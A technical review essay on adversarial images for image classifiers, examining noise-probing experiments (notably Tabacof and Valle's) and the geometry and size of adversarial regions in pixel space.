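# Probing adversarial images with random noise: the size and stability of adversarial regions in pixel space

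## Adversarial images and the question of isolated points

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although the classifier labeled the original correctly. The change is often too faint for a person to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first described the effect in image-recognition networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Persistent Classification* that it seems to occur in most deep networks, if not all.

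Researchers can study an adversarial image by adding random noise to it many times and recording the classifier's label each time. If the wrong label disappears under the lightest noise, the image was something like an isolated point. If the label persists, the image lies inside a larger region of misclassified images. Researchers disagreed early on about which result to expect.

### Images as points

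To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A greyscale picture 28 pixels wide and 28 high has 784 brightness values, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 784-dimensional space called pixel space. Every picture of that size, including pure static, is a point in this space, and a faint change to a picture moves its point a short distance.

Most of the experiments use one of three collections of images. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, or 784 dimensions. CIFAR-10 has colour photographs in ten classes. Each is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 dimensions. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and over 1.2 million training photographs. Its dimension depends on the size to which the photographs are shrunk for a given network. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (Tabacof and Valle, 2015)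 uses the network OverFeat, which takes 221 by 221 colour pixels, or 146,523 dimensions.

A classifier computes one score per class for each point and returns the class with the highest score. In doing so it divides pixel space into labelled regions. The decision boundary is the surface where the top label changes, which means that two classes tie for first place there. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, write the boundary between classes i and j as the set of points x where f_i(x) = f_j(x), with f_i the score of class i. (Where some third class scores higher still, that tie has no effect on the label.)

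A faint change does not turn a cat into a truck, so every point near a correctly classified picture should have the same label as that picture. If the classifier gives a nearby point a different label, that is an error. A connected set of such errors is an adversarial region, which many papers call a pocket or a blind spot.

### Distortions and attacks

Subtracting the original image from the adversarial one gives the distortion, which is also a list of n numbers. Its size can be measured in several ways. The Euclidean norm, or L2, is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm, or L∞, is the largest change to any single value. The two can differ greatly in high dimensions. With brightness running from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 to every value has a maximum norm of 0.01 in any dataset, but its Euclidean length is 0.28 on MNIST, 0.55 on CIFAR-10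 and 3.8 on OverFeat's inputs. Szegedy and colleagues reported a third quantity, the root-mean-square change per pixel. Multiplying it by √n (28 for MNIST) gives the Euclidean length.

An attack is a procedure for finding a distortion that makes the classifier give an image a wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses that label in advance. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, so the shortest untargeted distortion is never longer than the shortest targeted one.

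For noise probing, the important difference between attacks is where they stop. Some look for the shortest distortion that changes the label, so they end just across the boundary. One of these is the original method of Szegedy and colleagues, called L-BFGS after the numerical optimiser it uses. It minimises a weighted sum of the distortion's length and the classifier's loss on the target label, which falls as the classifier gives that label a higher probability. It then adjusts the weight to find the closest image that still gets the label. DeepFool, another of these attacks, steps repeatedly towards the nearest boundary as if the boundary were flat.

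The attack of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also minimises length, but it has a parameter, κ, that controls how far the image moves into the wrong region. The second term of its objective is max(max_{i≠t} Z_i − Z_t, −κ), where Z_t is the score of the target class t and the inner maximum runs over all the other classes. At κ = 0 this term stops decreasing once the target's score equals the highest other score. With a larger κ, it keeps decreasing until the target's score is ahead by κ, which moves the image deeper into the wrong region. At κ = 0, Carlini and Wagner produced distortions so small that rounding pixel values to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file could undo the attack, and they sometimes had to adjust the rounded image pixel by pixel to restore it.

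Other attacks use a fixed budget regardless of where the boundary lies. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step. It moves every pixel value by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss on the correct label. The image may land short of the boundary or well beyond it. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) divided this into many small steps and clipped the result to a box in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. Their basic iterative method (BIM) takes enough steps to reach the edge of the box. For a budget of 16 brightness levels out of 255, it takes 20 steps of one level each. Other papers call nearly the same procedure the iterative gradient sign method (IGSM) or projected gradient descent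 (PGD). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from random points inside the box and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The procedure doesn't stop when the label flips, so it usually continues past the boundary.

An image from a minimal attack can lose its wrong label under very light noise even if the adversarial region is enormous, because the image lies at the region's edge. How stable the label is under noise depends on both the region and how far into it the attack has moved the image.

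### How far random noise reaches

The usual noise is Gaussian, which means it adds an independent random amount to each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Most of these changes are small, but their combined length is large and surprisingly predictable.

The squared length of the noise is the sum of the squares of n changes, each square averaging σ², so the length is typically near σ√n. This typical length grows with n, but individual draws scatter around it by only about 0.7σ, however large n becomes. In high dimensions, practically all of the noise therefore lands in a thin shell at distance σ√n from the image, and almost none lands close by. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the numbers for σ = 0.1. In three dimensions, a typical draw has length 0.17. In the 3,072 dimensions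 of CIFAR-10, it has length 5.54, and nearly every draw falls between 5.3 and 5.8. The same σ gives 2.8 on MNIST and about 38 on OverFeat's inputs, so a noise scale is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the image.

These lengths are large compared with adversarial distortions. For one small MNIST network, Szegedy and colleagues needed an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel, a Euclidean length of about 1.6, to make it fail on every training image. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, a length of about 8.4, made the same network fail on 5% of them.

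### Pockets or regions

The idea of isolated points came from that contrast. Szegedy and colleagues also tried noise with σ = 1, which left the digits hardly readable, and accuracy was still 51%. A directed search always found errors, but far larger random changes mostly missed them, so the errors seemed rare. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial images as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find by sampling at random around an example, and ended the paper by comparing them to the rational numbers. A number drawn at random from the real line is almost never rational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number. Similarly, adversarial images might be too rare to turn up in a test set but still exist close to every image in it.

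*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates the analogy with a toy classifier meant to separate positive numbers from negative ones. It gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong, so it is almost never wrong on random inputs, but every input has errors arbitrarily close to it. The paper fairly objects that it is unclear why training would produce such a strange rule.

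Barring exact ties between classes, an adversarial image cannot literally be an isolated point. A neural network's scores change continuously with the pixel values, so if a wrong class leads by any margin at one point, it also leads at every point close enough. An "isolated point" can therefore only mean a very small region, and the dispute is about how large these regions are.

The 2013 paper itself contained evidence against small pockets. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Adversarial images made for a network trained on one half fooled a network of the same design trained on the other half only 5.9% of the time, against an error rate of 2.1% on clean test images. They then enlarged the distortions from about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, keeping their directions the same. The new images still fooled the original network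 every time, and fooled the other one 43% of the time. Gaussian noise of that size produced an error rate of 2.7%. If the pockets were tiny, the larger distortions should have moved the images out of them.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite a year later. They started from a linear score, a weighted sum w·x of the pixel values. Changing every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of dimensions. The maximum norm of the change stays at ε however large n is, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to n, so many imperceptible changes add up to a large one. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. If so, the exact position of an adversarial image matters little, because any large enough distortion that partly points in the right direction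 will cause an error, and the errors fill "broad subspaces".

They took one MNIST image of a 4, moved it along the FGSM direction, and plotted all ten class scores as ε varied. The wrong labels held over wide, unbroken ranges of ε. They concluded that adversarial images lie in contiguous regions along this line, "not in fine pockets", and explicitly rejected the comparison with the rational numbers. On their account, correct answers occupy only a thin sheet around the real data, which reverses the earlier picture. The plot is weak evidence for these claims because it shows only one image and one direction, and a region can be very long in one direction and narrow in the 783 others.

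Their better argument is that different models make the same errors. They made adversarial images using a deep network and showed them to a linear classifier. When both models misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. Broad adversarial regions would explain this agreement, provided that models trained on the same task place their boundaries in roughly the same positions, but tiny pockets produced by chance in one training run would not.

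The evidence for the linear explanation itself is weaker. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that the network is linear between an image and its FGSM counterpart, and found it false. The two points lay in different linear pieces of the network, and the FGSM direction crossed more pieces than random directions did. But Carlini and Wagner had earlier measured the target class's score along the straight line from original to adversarial image, for a thousand test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found it close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9. Both results can be true, since a line made of many short segments can still be nearly straight. Large adversarial regions require only that the boundary not fold back on itself too soon, so they can exist even if the network is not linear.

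Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first assumed that the blind spots containing adversarial images were "small and localized". If so, a little added noise should move an adversarial image out of its blind spot and restore the correct label. On MNIST, it mostly did not. In their convolutional network, noise with σ = 0.1 on the input and every hidden layer corrected the labels of somewhat more than 35% of the adversarial images, and no amount of noise lowered the error on these images to the error on clean ones. They concluded that the blind spots are relatively large and locally continuous.

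This is closer to a direct test than anything before it, but it probably altered some images more than was needed to fool the network. Szegedy and colleagues had tuned their attack separately for each image, while Gu and Rigazio saved time by using one setting for a whole dataset, chosen to make the network fail on at least 99% of the images. An image that needed a smaller change than the others probably ended up some way past its decision boundary, and that alone would make its wrong label more likely to persist.

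Most later work supports the view that adversarial images fill large regions. Paiton and colleagues found the boundary close to CIFAR-10 images along dozens of mutually perpendicular directions and in the space between them, and they read this as support for the view that adversarial images fill "dense regions". The later papers use "dense" to mean solid, whereas Szegedy and colleagues used it in the mathematical sense, for scattered points that come arbitrarily close to every point in the space.

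### What depends on the answer

Tabacof and Valle argue that adversarial images are much less worrying if they are isolated or lie in very thin pockets. An attacker would need a precise search to find one, and small disturbances would undo the result. Camera noise or image compression might be enough, and a defender could add a little noise on purpose. An image made for one network would also seldom work on another. These protections fail if the regions are large. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed them with a phone, without much care over lighting or angle, and a large fraction still fooled the classifier. Tabacof and Valle also use region size to explain why models share adversarial images. If the region is big enough, two networks with slightly different boundaries will both misclassify much of it.

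The noise experiments of 2013 could not settle whether adversarial images are isolated points, because they added noise to the original image. They showed that random noise seldom reaches an adversarial region, but in hundreds or thousands of dimensions it can miss even a very large region almost every time. Measuring the space around an adversarial image requires starting from that image, as Tabacof and Valle did in 2015.

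## The first noise-probing experiment

In 2014, Gu and Rigazio added noise to adversarial images to test whether it would correct the network's predictions. They averaged the predictions over 20 noisy runs and reported one error rate for each amount of noise. Tabacof and Valle instead used noise to study how the classifier labels the region around each image. They made 100 noisy copies of each adversarial image and each original, and recorded the classifier's label for every copy. Each copy is a probe, and an image's stability at a given amount of noise is the share of its probes that keep its label.

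Tabacof (2017), in *Exploring Adversarial Images in Deep Neural Networks*, a master's dissertation, described the experiment again with more detail on the method.

### Finding the adversarial images

The attacker's problem in its general form is to find the shortest distortion d that makes some wrong class more probable than the correct class c. Every pixel of the changed image x + d must also stay within the permitted brightness range, from L to U:

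minimise ‖d‖, subject to L ≤ x + d ≤ U and max_i (p_i − p_c) > 0,

where p_i is the probability that the classifier gives to class i at x + d. Tabacof points out that this problem is not convex even for a linear classifier, so a search can settle on a distortion that is only locally the shortest. A linear classifier gives the correct label on a convex set of points, and the attack has to land outside that set. Two points on opposite sides of it can both be wrong although the point midway between them is right.

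Tabacof and Valle therefore picked a wrong label a in advance and solved an easier problem, essentially the one that Szegedy and colleagues had used:

minimise ‖d‖² + C · H(p, p_A), subject to L ≤ x + d ≤ U.

Here p_A is the attacker's target distribution, which assigns probability 1 to label a and 0 to every other label. The cross-entropy H then equals −log p_a, the loss on label a, and the constant C sets the weight of that loss relative to the size of the distortion. With C = 0, the optimal distortion is zero. As C grows, the optimiser produces larger distortions, and at some point label a becomes the most probable label.

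The attack uses a bisection search to find the smallest C that works. It starts from a tiny value and doubles it until the image gets label a, which gives one value of C that fails and one that succeeds. It then tries the value halfway between them, which replaces the failing value if it fails and the successful value if it succeeds. The attack repeats this step until the gap is negligible, then returns the distortion from the last success.

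Each trial value of C needs its own optimisation. For this they used L-BFGS-B, the version of L-BFGS that respects limits on each variable, with at most 150 iterations, and they started each run from the distortion found by the previous run. The optimiser uses the gradient, which measures how the output responds to each pixel value. They computed it by backpropagation, as in training, because changing one value at a time would take almost 200,000 runs of the network for each gradient on a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels.

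The bisection largely determines where the adversarial images lie. For logistic regression, the easier problem is convex and its solution changes smoothly with C, so the smallest successful C puts the image almost exactly on the decision boundary. In a deep network, the solution can jump as C changes, so the image may land somewhat beyond the boundary. In both cases, the probes start near the edge of an adversarial region.

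### The noise and its scale

For each image, Tabacof and Valle computed the mean μ and variance σ² of the n pixel changes that make up its distortion. To make a probe, they added Gaussian noise with mean μ and variance λσ² to every pixel value. They then clamped the result, setting any value below L to L and any value above U to U. The multiplier λ ranged from 2⁻⁵ to 2⁵.

Since λ multiplies the variance, the standard deviation of the noise grows only as √λ. λ varies by a factor of 1,024, but the standard deviation ranges only from about 0.18 to 5.7 times that of the distortion. At λ = 1 the noise is about as long as the distortion, and at λ = 4 it is twice as long. The graphs have log₂ λ on the horizontal axis, so each unit to the right makes the noise about 41% longer. Tabacof writes that complete escape takes noise of "much higher variance" than the distortion, which makes the distance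 sound greater than it is, since noise with sixteen times the variance is only four times as long.

One hundred probes are enough for a rough estimate of an image's stability, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. If none of the 100 probes changes the label, then with 95% confidence at least 97% of such noise would leave it unchanged.

Tabacof reports that clamping had little effect on the noise statistics. That is plausible for photographs under faint noise, but hard to accept for strong noise on MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues describe MNIST images as essentially binary, so most pixel values lie near the upper or lower limit of the range. Strong noise pushes such a value past that limit about half the time, and clamping then removes nearly all of the change. This would shorten the noise vector by roughly 30%, and the noise left on a black background could only brighten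 pixels. The strongest MNIST noise was therefore probably weaker than its λ value implies, and less like Gaussian noise.

### The three cases

Tabacof and Valle ran the experiment on three combinations of images and classifier, with 125 adversarial images for each. The simplest classifier was logistic regression, which computes one weighted sum of the pixel values for each digit and converts the ten sums to probabilities. It mislabels about 7.5% of MNIST test images. The second was a small convolutional network on the same digits, with two convolutional layers and an error of 0.8%. The third was OverFeat, a pre-trained network with five convolutional and two fully connected layers, on ImageNet photographs. OverFeat came fourth in the 2013 ImageNet classification contest with a top-five error of 14.2%, which is the share of images whose correct label was not among its five highest-ranked labels.

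| Case | Pixel values | Test error | Average s.d. of distortion (of 255) | Length of distortion (0–1 scale) | S.d. of strongest noise (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 784 | about 7.5% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 104 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 784 | 0.8% | 23.0 | 2.5 | 130 |
| ImageNet, OverFeat | 146,523 | 14.2% (top five) | 1.9 | 2.9 | 11 |

The last two columns are calculated from the average standard deviation (s.d.) of the distortions. The length calculation assumes a mean change close to zero, and the strongest noise is √32 times the s.d.

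Because the MNIST distortions are larger and more visible, Tabacof concludes that the MNIST classifiers resist adversarial images better than OverFeat does. This is right about visibility, since OverFeat needed changes only about a tenth as large per pixel. Measured as distances in pixel space, however, the distortions are similar, and OverFeat's are slightly the longest. The same λ also produces very different amounts of noise in the two kinds of image. At λ = 32, the noise has a standard deviation of 40% to 50% of the brightness range for an MNIST digit, but only about 4% for a photograph.

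Tabacof and Valle also sampled the two datasets differently. For MNIST, they drew 125 correctly classified test images at random and gave each a random wrong label as its target. For ImageNet, they took five photographs from each of five classes (abaya, ambulance, banana, kit fox and volcano) and attacked each photograph five times, with the targets schooner, bolete, hook, lemur and safe. The 125 ImageNet experiments therefore rest on 25 photographs from five of the 1,000 classes. Because attacks on the same photograph are not independent tests, these results are less certain than results from 125 separate photographs would be.

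### Averages that cannot be right

Alongside the standard deviations, Tabacof and Valle list the mean pixel change in the distortions, but these figures make no sense as published. On the scale from 0 to 255, they are 30.7 for logistic regression, 27.5 for the convolutional network and 118.4 for OverFeat. An average change of 118.4 would brighten a photograph by almost half the full range, yet the adversarial photographs look practically identical to the originals. Such a distortion would also have a length of about 178 on the 0–1 scale, some sixty times the length in the table.

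The dissertation repeats the figures without comment, and the documentation of the released code does not explain them. A likely explanation lies in how programs prepared photographs for OverFeat. Tabacof and Valle used the software Torch7. In *How to do normalization on pretrained imagenet models?*, a question to the Torch7 mailing list, Felix (2015) quoted a line of code that subtracts 118.380948 from every pixel value and divides the result by 61.896913. The first constant rounds to 118.4. To reverse this preparation, a program must multiply by the second constant and then add the first. Adding the first constant to a distortion is a mistake, because a distortion is the difference between two images and the constant has already cancelled out.

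If that mistake produced the OverFeat figure, the true mean change is close to zero. The MNIST figures are consistent with the same mistake, since Tabacof also standardised those images by their global mean, and the average MNIST training pixel has a brightness of about 33 out of 255. This is an inference from matching numbers, but the match is close and the alternative is implausible.

Adding a constant does not change a standard deviation, so the standard deviations should be sound, and they agree with earlier work. Divided by 255, OverFeat's standard deviation of 1.9 becomes 0.0075, and logistic regression's is 0.072. Szegedy and colleagues had found average distortions of 0.0065 for AlexNet, another ImageNet network, and 0.062 for a linear classifier similar to the logistic regression.

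A worse but unlikely possibility is that the mistaken mean also entered the noise, since the formula for a probe includes μ. Every OverFeat probe would then have been washed out, however small λ was, but the original photographs were very stable under the noise.

### What happened to the labels

Tabacof and Valle presented the results as graphs, with no table of percentages, so the findings concern the order and shape of the curves. The main finding is that noise of the same magnitude as the adversarial distortion did not eliminate the wrong labels. Only considerably stronger noise moved the probes completely out of the adversarial region, and this was clearest for OverFeat. The original images were much more stable than the adversarial images at the same noise levels.

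These are averages over 125 experiments, and individual images varied widely. Some lost their label under slight noise, and others never lost it within the range of λ tested. Tabacof and Valle drew a separate curve for each experiment to show this. They did not reduce each curve to a single number, such as persistence, later researchers' term for the noise scale at which the label begins to change.

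When the 125 OverFeat experiments on ImageNet were ranked by stability at λ = 1, the curve fell steeply from top to bottom, because nearly every image either kept its label in all of its probes or lost it in all of them. The ranked curves for MNIST sloped down gently, because many images kept their label in some probes and lost it in others. An average stability of 60% on ImageNet would therefore mean mostly that 60% of the images are stable, while on MNIST it would mean that many individual images are partly stable.

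On MNIST, weak noise returned more of the adversarial images to the correct label with logistic regression than with the convolutional network. At the strongest noise, however, more images kept their adversarial label with logistic regression.

### From stability to size

In the abstract, Tabacof and Valle write that adversarial images "appear in large regions in the pixel space". In the conclusion, they write more cautiously that many of these images, though not necessarily all, lie in relatively dense regions. The experiment supports the more cautious claim well. At λ = 1, a probe lands about as far from the adversarial image as the original image is. When nearly all the probes at that distance keep the wrong label, the adversarial image cannot be an isolated point or sit in a tiny pocket, because a tiny pocket would contain almost none of them. The probes could instead have landed in separate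 regions with the same wrong label, but this would be an odd coincidence for an image that keeps its label in all 100 probes at every noise level up to λ = 1.

Stability under random noise does not, however, measure the distance to the nearest boundary. The attack stopped close to the boundary, so there is a correctly labelled point a very short distance from each adversarial image, and the probes often missed it even though they went many times further. A region can be wide in nearly all directions and very narrow in a few. Random noise also moves an image much less towards any particular boundary than a distortion of the same length aimed at that boundary, so even a flat boundary close by would produce some of these results. The comparison with the distortion's length is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because the original lies in one specific direction and random noise of the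 same length is unlikely to lead back to it.

The greater stability of the originals has a similar weakness as evidence. The full distortion separates each original from its adversarial image, and most or all of that distance is on the correct side of the boundary, so the adversarial image is barely across. The experiment therefore compared a point well inside one region with a point at the edge of another, and the first point would be more stable even if the two regions were equally large. A fairer test would have moved the adversarial images further into their regions before adding noise.

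Logistic regression can be used to check the method, although Tabacof and Valle did not use it that way. Its boundaries are flat, so the set of points with any given label is convex. If an adversarial image has the label 3, every point on the straight line from that image to any correctly labelled 3 also has the label 3. This means that none of its adversarial images can lie in a small isolated region. Yet on MNIST, these were the images that a little noise most often returned to their original label. Low stability is therefore no evidence of a small region, although high stability is good evidence of a large one.

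### Noise with heavier tails

Gaussian noise differs from an adversarial distortion in at least two ways. It changes each pixel independently, whereas a distortion has spatial structure, so neighbouring pixels may change together. The sizes of a distortion's changes also have a heavier-tailed distribution, with most pixels changing very little and a few changing a lot.

Excess kurtosis measures this. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3, so a normal distribution scores zero. The distortions' excess kurtosis averaged 7.8 for logistic regression, 17.6 for the convolutional network and 6.5 for OverFeat.

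Tabacof and Valle ran a second round of probes to see whether the tails of the distortion's pixel distribution matter. For each pixel of a probe, they drew one of the distortion's pixel changes at random, with replacement. The resulting noise has the same mean, variance and tails as the distortion but none of its spatial arrangement. Its strength is fixed, so they compared it only with Gaussian noise at λ = 1.

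The heavy-tailed noise changed more of OverFeat's labels than the other noise did, around both the adversarial images and the originals. The two kinds of noise had much the same effect on the MNIST classifiers. Tabacof and Valle conclude that the nature of the noise matters, and they consider studying the role of spatial correlations an important next step.

The pattern is puzzling, however. If heavy tails were the cause, the effect should be largest where the tails are heaviest. Of the three, the tails were heaviest for the convolutional network on MNIST, where the two kinds of noise behaved alike, and lightest for OverFeat. In theory, too, OverFeat should have been the least sensitive to the shape of the tails, because it has 146,523 pixel values. When a classifier responds almost linearly to small changes, the noise changes a score by a weighted sum of thousands of independent amounts.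 By the central limit theorem, this sum is close to normal whatever the distribution of each amount, unless a few pixels have most of the weight.

The tails alone therefore probably don't explain the difference. OverFeat may respond to isolated large changes in a strongly non-linear way, perhaps because its early layers process small patches and so average few pixels. The difference could also come from the particular 25 photographs. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and a test with artificial noise of fixed variance and adjustable tails would have been more informative.

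### Shallow and deep classifiers

Tabacof and Valle are inconsistent about which MNIST classifier is harder to fool. In the abstract, they write that the shallow classifier, logistic regression, "seems more robust" than the deep network on the same task. In the conclusion, they write only that it seems no more susceptible than the deep network. Tabacof kept both claims in the dissertation.

The evidence doesn't fit either wording perfectly, and it fits the abstract's least. The deep convolutional network needed larger distortions, with an average standard deviation of 23.0 compared with 18.3. If the published margins of 9.4 and 11.3 describe the spread across the 125 images, the gap of 4.7 is more than three times its standard error. The deep network was therefore more robust by the usual measure, the length of the distortion needed to fool it.

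The probes could support the abstract in one respect, since light noise rescued more of the adversarial images made for logistic regression than of those made for the convolutional network. But strong noise rescued fewer of them. At the same λ, the convolutional network's images received noise about a quarter stronger because their distortions were larger, which may partly explain why they lost their labels more often at the top of the range. Under light noise, fewer of the network's images were rescued despite the stronger noise, so that difference is harder to dismiss.

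Szegedy and colleagues had already attacked three linear classifiers on MNIST in their 2013 work, although Tabacof presents logistic regression as an extension of that work to a shallow classifier. They had no MNIST results for convolutional networks yet. Fooling the linear classifiers took average distortions of 0.062, 0.1 and 0.14 per pixel, rising with the strength of the penalty on large weights during training. Fooling two networks with hidden layers took 0.058 and 0.065. The penalty made more difference than depth did, although the most heavily penalised classifier also got 20% of ordinary test images wrong. A comparison of one shallow classifier with one deep one can therefore easily favour either.

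The comparison bears on the theory of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. Tabacof and Valle reasoned that, if so, logistic regression should be especially easy to fool, but it did not seem easier to fool than a deep network. They suggested that the phenomenon may be more complex. Their objection is fairly weak, since a deep network that behaves almost linearly should be about as vulnerable as logistic regression.

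By the end of the dissertation, Tabacof had changed his mind and accepted the linear explanation because of a later experiment on MNIST and photographs of house numbers. For each image, he varied C over a wide range instead of searching for the smallest value that works. As the distortion grew, the probability of the target label stayed low and then rose suddenly, which looks non-linear. The sudden rise disappeared when he converted the probabilities to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which undoes the final step that maps a network's scores into the range from 0 to 1. The log-odds changed roughly in proportion to the size of the distortion.

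That result is also evidence about the size of adversarial regions. If the target label's lead keeps growing at a steady rate as the attack moves past the boundary, the region extends some distance beyond it. This evidence covers only the directions found by the attack, and the points may not lie on one straight line because each distortion came from a separate optimisation. The noise probes tested random directions, but they started at the region's edge.

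## Why random noise seldom crosses a nearby boundary

An adversarial image can lie just past a decision boundary and still keep its wrong label under noise many times longer than its distance to that boundary. This happens even if the boundary is flat, because very little of the noise points towards it.

### The half-space model

Suppose the boundary near an image is a flat plane, and the region with the image's label is the half-space on the image's side of it. The image's depth is its distance m from the plane. Let u be the unit vector pointing from the image straight at the plane. Noise z moves the image towards the plane by u·z = u₁z₁ + … + u_n z_n. The rest of the noise moves it parallel to the plane, which cannot change the label. A probe therefore keeps the image's label exactly when u·z is less than m.

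Each z_i is an independent normal variable with standard deviation σ. Their weighted sum is also normal, with variance σ²(u₁² + … + u_n²), which equals σ² because u has length 1. It follows that

stability = Φ(m/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. The number of dimensions does not appear. It affects only the total length of the noise, which is about σ√n, while the part that points at the boundary is typically about σ. On CIFAR-10 the whole is about 55 times as long as that part.

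As σ grows, stability falls from 1 towards one half but never below it, because half of all probes move away from the plane and those always keep their label.

Ford and colleagues explain the same result with a sphere. The probes lie close to a sphere centred on the image, and the boundary plane cuts a cap off it. In high dimensions, most of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so a plane that cuts off even 1% of the surface must pass very near the centre. They reverse the formula to calculate the distance from the image to the boundary as m = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where μ is the share of probes that change label. On CIFAR-10, if 1% of probes at σ = 0.1 change label, the boundary is 0.23 from the image, while the probes are 5.54 from it.

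### A worked example

Suppose an image has 3,072 pixel values, and a distortion of length 0.5 moves it perpendicularly across a flat boundary to a point 0.05 beyond it. The adversarial image then has a depth of 0.05, and the original has a depth of 0.45 on the other side.

| σ | Noise length | Adversarial image: share keeping label | Original image: share keeping label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.009 | 0.5 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
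| 0.03 | 1.7 | 95% | almost 100% |
| 0.05 | 2.8 | 84% | almost 100% |
| 0.095 | 5.3 | 70% | almost 100% |
| 0.2 | 11 | 60% | 99% |
| 0.86 | 48 | 52% | 70% |

Noise as long as the distortion has a σ of about 0.009. The ratio of the depth m to σ is then about 5.5, and only one probe in 65 million changes label. For 30% of probes to change label, m/σ must fall to 0.52. This requires a σ of about 0.095, which gives noise of length 5.3, ten times the length of the distortion and a hundred times the depth. Bell and colleagues use this threshold, at which 70% of probes keep their label, so persistence in this model is always 1.9 times the depth.

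The original image needs noise nine times as strong as the adversarial image does before 30% of its probes leave its region. Both regions are half-spaces, so the difference comes entirely from the original's greater distance from the boundary.

### What survival under noise shows

A half-space is infinitely large, so the example does not show whether an image in a small region could also stay inside it under such noise. That depends on the region's shape. In each region below, the nearest boundary is 0.05 from the image, again in 3,072 dimensions, and the image is at the centre of the last three regions.

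| Region | Noise length at which 30% of probes leave | Share keeping label under extremely strong noise |
|---|---|---|
| Half-space | 5.3 | one half |
| Slab between parallel planes 0.1 apart | 2.7 | none |
| Cube with sides of 0.1 | 0.7 | none |
| Ball of radius 0.05 | 0.05 | none |

A probe leaves the cube when any one of the 3,072 values changes by more than 0.05. Surprisingly, at σ = 0.009 only about one probe in 10,000 does so, because such a large change is very rare for a single value. Noise as long as the distortion therefore rules out the ball, but not a cube only 0.1 wide along every axis. Probes stay inside the cube because it reaches much further diagonally, and its wall is about 0.7 away in a typical random direction.

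If it takes strong noise to move an image out of an adversarial region, the region extends a fair distance in most random directions. Its boundary can still be very close in other directions, and its volume can be tiny.

The dimension of the images also matters when the noise is as long as the distortion. Suppose an attack stops past a flat boundary by 1% of the distortion's length. Then 99.99% of probes with this noise keep the adversarial label on OverFeat's higher-dimensional inputs, but only 61% do on MNIST. This could explain why many of Tabacof and Valle's OverFeat images kept that label in every probe, while many of their MNIST images kept it in only some.

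Other OverFeat images lost their label in every probe, which a single flat boundary cannot produce. If fewer than half of the probes keep the label, some that moved away from the nearest boundary must have lost it, so either that boundary curves around the image or the probes crossed another one. With only 100 probes, chance alone can lower the share that keep the label to about 40%, so only a share below that is clear evidence against a single flat boundary.

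### Several classes and pixel limits

With ten classes, an image can have up to nine boundaries. If their depths are m₁, m₂ and so on, the share of probes that change label is at most the sum of 1 − Φ(m_i/σ) over all the boundaries. Under faint noise, the nearest boundary usually contributes almost all of this sum, so the half-space model works well. Under strong noise, the other boundaries also matter. For example, two perpendicular boundaries at the same depth m give a stability of Φ(m/σ)², which falls towards one quarter as σ grows.

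Stability can fall below one half even for a linear classifier, which has no curved boundary between any two classes. Under extremely strong noise, the starting image hardly affects the label of a probe. The shares of the ten labels add up to 1, so at most one label can have more than half of the probes.

Clamping noisy pixel values to the permitted range can also make the formula inaccurate. A clamped black pixel can only become brighter, by 0.4σ on average, so every probe includes the same average shift. If that shift points towards the boundary, stability can fall below one half even though the boundary is flat. If it points away, stability stays higher than the formula predicts. The formula is therefore most reliable for faint noise or unclamped images.

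If the noise is stronger in some pixels than in others, or is correlated across pixels, the model still applies with σ replaced by the standard deviation of the noise along u. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved bounds for this general case in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*. They also tested the network VGG-19 on ImageNet photographs, adding noise only to the nearly white pixels. The noise length at which 15% of noisy copies changed label was roughly between ½√n and 2√n times the depth, as they had predicted, though it sometimes exceeded this range for images with many white pixels.

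### Between random noise and a directed attack

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, connect random noise and adversarial distortions in one formula. They search a random k-dimensional subspace for the shortest distortion that changes the label. With k = n the search is an ordinary attack, and with k = 1 it can only move along one random line. They call the cases in between "semi-random".

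For a flat boundary, the formula follows from the arrow u. A random subspace captures on average a fraction k/n of u's squared length, so the captured part is about √(k/n) long. Moving a distance t in the best available direction brings the image closer to the boundary by t√(k/n). The shortest distortion in the subspace is therefore about

m√(n/k).

Along a single random line, the distance to the boundary is √n times the depth. But a subspace with 1% of the dimensions contains a distortion that reaches the boundary at only ten times the depth, which may still be too faint to see. An attacker therefore needs little freedom in choosing directions.

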